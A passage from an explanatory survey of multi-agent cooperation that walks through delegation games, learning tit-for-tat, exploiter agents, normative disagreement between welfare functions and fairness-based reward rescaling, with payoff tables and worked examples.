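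Any of the other three types can invade a population of only other-regarding learners. Other-regarding learners can last in a mixed population, but only if realistic learners are also present. Selfish learners aren't stable either, because realistic learners defect against them and sometimes learn to cooperate with each other. Realistic learners have the same advantage over selfish ones as minimum-based agents have over own-payoff agents in the table of types. They don't need to see anyone's utility function to gain this advantage, because being exploited gives them low enough utility that they learn to defect.

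Dridi and Akçay couldn't calculate how often two learners would settle on cooperation when defection was also possible, so they treated this probability as a free parameter. In simulations with games of 150 rounds, they let all four rewards evolve freely. With benefits of 2, 4, 6 and 8 times the cost, the reward for mutual cooperation was positive 56–59% of the time, while the reward for being exploited was positive only 11–28% of the time. Overall cooperation increased with the ratio of benefit to cost, but the selfish pattern still occurred about 15–20% of the time at every ratio.

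The results were much the same when games lasted fifty rounds, but when they lasted only ten, the selfish pattern was the most common at every ratio. Learners that could have cooperated with some partners and defected against others didn't have time to tell them apart, whereas selfish learners only had to learn to defect. A slow learner may therefore be open to exploitation even with a utility that protects a well-informed agent.

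In another set of simulations, each learner's reward was calculated from both players' payoffs. When the benefit was large compared with the cost, learners evolved to give more weight to their partner's payoff when their own was high. This made mutual defection less common, but one-sided exploitation replaced it and mutual cooperation didn't increase, because all four outcomes were rewarding for these learners and they could settle into any of them.

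### Delegation games

Designers who can't choose every agent's utility may also want to know how well their own agents serve them. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study people, called *principals*, who each hand their decisions to an agent. The agents play one game with their own utilities, and the same actions determine the principals' payoffs in a second game.

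In one example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car gets a utility of 6 from the motorway or 2 from the beach road, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the dominant choice, so both cars take it and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. This is a failure of *cooperation*, whereas a failure of *control* occurs if a car takes the motorway when its passenger would rather see the beach.

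Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem into alignment, which concerns what the agents want, and capabilities, which concern how well they pursue it. This gives four measures, and a score of 1 is the best on each:

- *Individual alignment* measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. A score of 0 means they are exactly opposed.
- *Individual capability* measures how close an agent comes to its best reply, given what the others do.
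- *Collective alignment* measures how closely the agents' preferences match one another's.
- *Collective capability* measures how much of the possible improvement over their worst equilibrium the agents achieve together.

To compare preferences, they put utilities on a common scale. In their experiments, they subtract the average over all outcomes from each utility, then divide by the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An own-payoff agent in the running example has utilities of 4, 1, 5 and 2, which become about 0.32, −0.63, 0.63 and −0.32. Averaging the two players' payoffs gives 4, 3, 3 and 2, which become about 0.71, 0, 0 and −0.71. The straight-line distance between the two scaled lists is about 1.05. Individual alignment is 1 minus half this distance, or about 0.47.

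The table applies the two alignment measures to pairs of agents of each type, assuming that each principal cares only about its own payoff.

| Both agents' utility | Individual alignment | Collective alignment | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Average | 0.47 | 1 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0.39 | 1 | 4, or 2 if both defect |

The agents that match their principals' preferences perfectly produce the worst result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be far larger than in the running example, even if both agents also choose their best replies perfectly. To measure the loss, they subtract the principals' actual average payoff from the best possible average. They then divide by the difference between the average if every principal got their best outcome and the average if every principal got their worst. In the running example, the loss is (4 − 2)/(5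 − 1), or 0.5. With payoffs of 100, 99, 1 and 0, it is 0.98, and other payoffs bring it as close to 1 as we like.

Collective alignment isn't sufficient either. Two agents may want nearly the same things, yet the only equilibrium of their game may have a loss close to the maximum. Sourbut and colleagues show this with games in which collective alignment and the loss both approach 1 as the number of actions grows.

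Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the principals' loss. The limit includes separate terms for agents that want something different from their principals, agents that choose badly, and agents that fail to work together. A fourth term covers cases in which the agents' utilities give the principals the wrong relative weights. This term is zero if every agent's utility is on the same scale relative to its principal's, or if the agents have identical preferences.

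The earlier dollars-and-dimes example shows why this last term is needed. If one agent counts its principal's payoffs in dollars and the other in dimes, both can be perfectly aligned with their principals. But if they jointly maximise the sum of their utilities, the second agent again exploits the first. Neither principal could then do better without the other doing worse, yet the principals average 3 dollars instead of 4.

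Sourbut and colleagues describe good control and good cooperation as necessary and sufficient "in general" for good outcomes. The theorem supports the claim that they are sufficient, once the scales match. But they aren't necessary in every game. The average-based agents have an individual alignment of only 0.47, yet their principals get the best possible average payoff. Poor alignment can allow a large loss but doesn't always cause one. Poor alignment still matters in the prisoner's dilemma, because an average-based agent keeps cooperating when its partner exploits it, and its principal would prefer it to stop.

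The measures also suggest that designers could escape the dilemma by keeping own-payoff agents, which have an individual alignment of 1, and trying to raise their collective capability through commitments, communication or institutions. Sourbut and colleagues note that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect, so agents with these abilities would in effect be playing a different game.

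Sourbut and colleagues tested the theorem's limits on randomly generated games, changing one measure at a time and keeping the others at 0.9. They generated 25 games at each step when the games had about ten outcomes. The principals' average payoff rose with each measure, and they concluded that alignment mattered more than capabilities in games this small, where coordination is easy. The general pattern was similar in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the limits became looser.

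They also tried to estimate the four measures from a limited number of observed outcomes in 100 random games. Capabilities were much harder to estimate than alignment, because judging how well agents play requires comparing what they achieved with alternatives they may never have tried. Observers who only see agents working together also can't tell how well each would do alone.

Estimating alignment this way requires data on the utilities of both the agents and their principals, which a rival designer has little reason to reveal. Sourbut and colleagues also take the agents as given and don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. A group of designers can use their measures to judge how well a set of agents would serve the group, but one of them may still gain by secretly replacing its own agent.

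## Agents that share a welfare function and punish departures from it

In the running example, two designers who both submit averaging agents earn 4 each, but either could gain by secretly submitting a selfish agent. Punishment can remove this gain. Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020) proposed *learning tit-for-tat*, in which each agent learns to maximise a shared welfare function and punishes a partner that seems to be learning something else.

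### Learning equilibrium

Each designer submits a learning algorithm before play begins and can't change it afterwards. Clifton and Riché distinguish the *base game*, which the agents play, from the *learning game* between the designers. In the learning game, a strategy is a learning algorithm, and a designer's payoff is its agent's long-run average payoff. A *learning equilibrium* is a pair of algorithms where neither designer can gain by submitting a different one. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2003.

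Two algorithms can settle on a Nash equilibrium of the base game without being in a learning equilibrium. Suppose two patient learners each find the best reply to any fixed strategy, but settle into mutual defection with each other and earn 2 a round. One designer could instead submit a program that always plays tit-for-tat. The other designer's learner would then find that cooperating is its best reply, and both would earn 4 a round.

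A learning equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. For example, two programs that always defect form a learning equilibrium. Clifton and Riché therefore look for a *welfare-optimal* learning equilibrium, meaning one that also maximises a welfare function. In their experiments, they use the sum of the two payoffs as the welfare function.

### Punishing for a limited time

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich adapted tit-for-tat to deep learning in 2017. In a grid world such as the Coin Game, no single move counts as cooperation, so an agent can't copy its partner's last move. Before it meets its partner, their agent trains a cooperative policy, which maximises the sum of the payoffs, and a punishment policy. During play, it estimates how much the partner gains by departing from the cooperative policy, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection.

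Learning tit-for-tat has to do this while both agents are still learning. A partner that makes a bad move may be defecting, but it may also be exploring or may not yet have learned what maximises the sum. The agent therefore asks whether the partner is following a cooperative learning algorithm:

1. It trains a cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards, and a punishment policy on the negative of the partner's reward.
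2. It plays the cooperative policy for an episode, with some random exploration that decreases over time.
3. At the end of the episode, it tests whether the partner's moves fit a learner that is also maximising the sum.
4. If they don't fit, it announces a punishment, plays the punishment policy for one episode, and returns to step 2.

In the running example, the cooperative policy is to cooperate and the punishment policy is to defect. Unlike an agent playing grim trigger, this agent gives its partner another chance after each punishment.

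An earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, offers a proof that a scheme of this kind is a learning equilibrium if each agent can check exactly whether its partner followed the algorithm. The agents divide play into blocks. If the partner departs from the scheme at any point in a block, the agent punishes it throughout the next block. The blocks must be long because the agent needs data to learn how to punish, and the punishment needs time to lower the partner's average payoff. The proof also assumes that no early event permanently changes what the agents can earn, an assumption Clifton and Riché call unrealistic.

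The proof appears to leave out what a defector gains before the punishment starts. In the proof, the partner gets the cooperative payoff throughout any block in which the agent cooperates, even if the partner defects in that block. The omission doesn't matter in the running example when blocks are equally long, because a partner that defects throughout one block gets 5 a round there and 2 a round in the next. That averages 3.5, less than the 4 from cooperating. But if T is 6.5, the average is 4.25, so the partner does better by defecting, even though 2R is still greater than T + S. Punishing each block of defection for two blocks would fix this by lowering the average to 3.5.

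### False alarms and undetected defection

In the experiments, agents see each other's moves but not the policies behind them, so they need a statistical test, which compares two explanations of the partner's recent moves. The first is that the partner is a cooperative learner with some rate of exploration, which the agent estimates. The second is that the partner follows whatever policy best fits its moves. The second explanation is more flexible, so it will often fit a little better by chance.

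To judge whether the difference is large enough, the agent repeatedly draws random samples from its record of recent moves and compares how well the two explanations fit each sample. It punishes if the flexible explanation fits better in more than a fraction q of the samples, so a higher q makes the agent more lenient.

To see how the cutoff works, suppose a cooperative learner should by now defect only through exploration, in 5% of rounds, and the flexible explanation matches the partner's actual defection rate. The agent draws samples of 20 moves from the last 200, as in the earlier draft.

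| Partner's defections in 200 rounds | Samples in which the flexible explanation fits better | q = 0.55 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61% | punish | cooperate | cooperate |
| 30 | 82% | punish | punish | cooperate |
| 50 | 91% | punish | punish | cooperate |
| 60 | 96% | punish | punish | punish |

An opponent that knows the agent uses q = 0.95 can defect in a quarter of the rounds without triggering punishment. It then earns an average of 4.25 and leaves the agent with 3.25. A lower cutoff reduces this loss but makes the agent more likely to punish a partner that merely explored a little more than usual.

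In the Coin Game, false alarms can occur even without exploration, because several paths to a coin may be equally short. If the agent expects its partner to take one path and the partner takes another, the test can wrongly flag this as defection. In the earlier draft, Clifton and Riché handled this by training the agents to keep their choices varied. Later, they treated moves of nearly equal value as equally good. They say the earlier version needed a fair amount of tuning.

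An agent that is punishing its partner looks like a defector, so agents announce their punishments. The partner then leaves those moves out of its records and doesn't punish in return, so one false alarm doesn't set off a chain of retaliation. But the rule relies on honest announcements, because an opponent that announced a punishment in every episode could defect each time without being punished.

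### Results against cooperative, selfish and exploitative opponents

Clifton and Riché tested the algorithm in the Coin Game and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, plus a little random noise. Each episode lasted 20 steps. With q = 0.95, pairs of learning tit-for-tat agents reached mutual cooperation in both games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, play against an ordinary selfish learner ended in mutual defection. In the earlier draft's Coin Game experiment, the selfish learner did worse against learning tit-for-tat than against another selfish learner, but learning tit-for-tat also earned very little. Defecting is the best reply to a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, so punishment doesn't lower the agent's own payoff there. In the Coin Game, a policy trained only to hurt the partner may miss rewards the agent could have collected.

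The experiments also included an *exploiter*, which runs a copy of the test. It takes a selfish action when it predicts that the test will miss it, and otherwise follows the cooperative policy. Even when given the agent's cutoff, the exploiter eventually cooperated, probably because it predicted that defection would bring punishment.

It could still profit before play settled down. The next table gives average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, with the first designer's payoff first. The first designer always submits learning tit-for-tat and chooses its cutoff. The second submits either the same algorithm or an exploiter, whose cutoff is its guess of the first agent's cutoff.

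| Second designer's choice | First agent has q = 0.55 | First agent has q = 0.75 | First agent has q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter, 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
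| Exploiter, 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter, 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Two lenient agents earn −1.11 each, close to the −1 from steady cooperation. Two strict agents do worse, probably because of false alarms. If the first agent is lenient, the second designer can raise its payoff from −1.11 to −0.98 by submitting an exploiter that guesses the cutoff correctly. The first designer's payoff then falls to −1.41. But if the first agent is strict, the same exploiter gets −1.81.

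A designer can therefore benefit from keeping its cutoff unpredictable. In the only equilibrium of this table, the first designer sets its cutoff at 0.95 with probability 0.88 and at 0.55 otherwise. The second chooses strict learning tit-for-tat with probability 0.88 and the most optimistic exploiter otherwise. They earn −1.23 and −1.08 on average, both well above the −2 from mutual defection. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the payoffs have standard errors of up to 0.1, which is larger than some of the differences between them.

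Over a longer period, every pairing in the table converged to about −1 for each player. The exploiter's early gains therefore disappear from the long-run average, the payoff used to define a learning equilibrium. A designer who cares about the first 4,000 steps would still want those gains. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) includes such gains in a model of firms that choose learning rates for their pricing algorithms. The algorithms always end up at competitive prices, so the firms compare the discounted profits they earn on the way there. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own learning rate.

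The experiments support learning tit-for-tat only against the opponents that Clifton and Riché tried. The agents must also know each other's rewards, which gives designers a reason to misreport them. A designer who overstated their agent's payoffs tenfold could make the sum of reported payoffs highest when that agent exploits the other, as in the example with dollars and dimes.

### When the sum and the minimum disagree

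In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, the designers don't need to agree on whether to maximise the sum of the payoffs or the minimum payoff, because both are highest at mutual cooperation. An agent that enforces the sum and one that enforces the minimum therefore both require mutual cooperation.

The two can conflict when the players' payoffs differ. For example, suppose mutual cooperation pays player 1 6 and player 2 only 3:

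| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defection is still dominant for both players. The sum of their payoffs is highest if both always cooperate. But the smaller of their two long-run average payoffs is highest if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 defects in three rounds out of seven, which gives each an average of about 3.86. If player 1's agent enforces the outcome that maximizes the sum and player 2's enforces the one that maximizes the smaller average, the first agent will punish those three defections as violations. The second agent may then punish the first for rejecting an outcome it considers fair. While both are punishing, each earns 2, although both designers wanted cooperation.

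*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *normative disagreement* for cases where agents fail to coordinate because their designers trained them separately to maximise different welfare functions. The paper's simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

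| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher sum (5 against 4), and Stravinsky has the higher minimum (2 against 1). Tossing a coin that both players can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have a higher product (4.5) than the payoffs from either concert alone (4). Each choice is best by one reasonable standard, but if the players follow different standards, they can end up at different concerts and get nothing. If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other, a coin toss would satisfy all three standards.

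Stastny and colleagues measured the effect on learners by training agents in this game, and also in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and an asymmetric version of it. They then paired agents that had trained separately. Some agents used Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat with a choice of welfare function, and others used LOLA, which takes the partner's next learning step into account.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but its training runs in Bach or Stravinsky settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

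The mistaken punishments described above also occurred in the asymmetric Coin Game. Agents in this game can pick up shared coins together, which maximises the sum of their payoffs but benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent can also pick up other coins alone. A fairness rule lets the agent that benefits less take some of those other coins, but agents that enforced maximising the sum treated this as defection and punished it.

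### Accepting more than one idea of fairness

Stastny and colleagues proposed giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions.

They tested this in the asymmetric Coin Game with two welfare functions: the sum of the players' payoffs, and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and 1 means the outcome is the best possible according to at least one of the functions.

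| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts the sum | Second agent accepts the penalised sum | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The penalised sum | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first agent enforced only the sum and the second enforced only the penalised sum, the score was just 0.12. Making either agent flexible raised it to at least 0.69. When the two functions were swapped, the disagreement did no harm, and the score was 0.92. This may be because the second agent benefits less from the shared coins. If it enforces the sum, it never takes the extra coins that its partner would let it take, so neither agent has anything to punish.

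Flexibility also has a cost, because a stubborn partner can take advantage of it. In the concert game, suppose each designer can submit an agent that insists on its preferred concert or one that accepts either. If two flexible agents settle on each concert equally often, the designers' average payoffs are:

| | Player 2's agent insists on Stravinsky | Player 2's agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|
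| Player 1's agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1's agent accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Two flexible agents aren't an equilibrium, because either designer would gain by making its agent stubborn. In both equilibria where the designers choose without randomising, one agent is stubborn and the other gives way. The designers' disagreement about the concert therefore becomes a disagreement about whose agent will be stubborn.

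Stastny and colleagues prove a general limit on how far an unexploitable agent can avoid this problem. Suppose two pairs of policies are each in equilibrium but maximise different welfare functions. If one agent comes from the first pair and the other from the second, each player gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two equilibria. In the concert game, these limits are 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. An agent could do better against such a partner only with a policy that is not in equilibrium, which would leave it open to exploitation. Both players can do much worse than these limits, because two agents that treat each other's first unexpected move as a violation may punish each other forever.

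An agreed rule can avoid these conflicts but still suit the game poorly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both prisoners cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the partner serves one. If only the prisoner with the earlier conviction defects, that prisoner serves five years and the partner serves three. Defecting saves the prisoner a year and also narrows the gap between them from five years to two, so envy makes defection more attractive even though the partner has cooperated.

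To fix this, Demir and colleagues compare each agent's reward with the range of its own past rewards. After this rescaling, both prisoners score 0.67 under mutual cooperation, so neither has a reason to envy the other. The method also gives agents with more influence a greater duty to cooperate. Demir and colleagues report that it produced cooperation faster than earlier fairness rewards in asymmetric games. However, both designers would have to agree to rescale rewards in the same way.

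Language models already seem to share a simple rule of dividing things equally. In the negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two models needed different resources for their projects, so an unequal division could benefit both. They still asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The paper suggests that the models use equal division as a shortcut instead of finding out what the other needs.

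Designers could also try to influence the outcome through how their agents explore. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows that exploration rules can determine which of a game's approximate equilibria learners play most of the time. This could help two designers who want the same outcome. If they disagree, each has a reason to choose a rule that favours the equilibrium that designer prefers.
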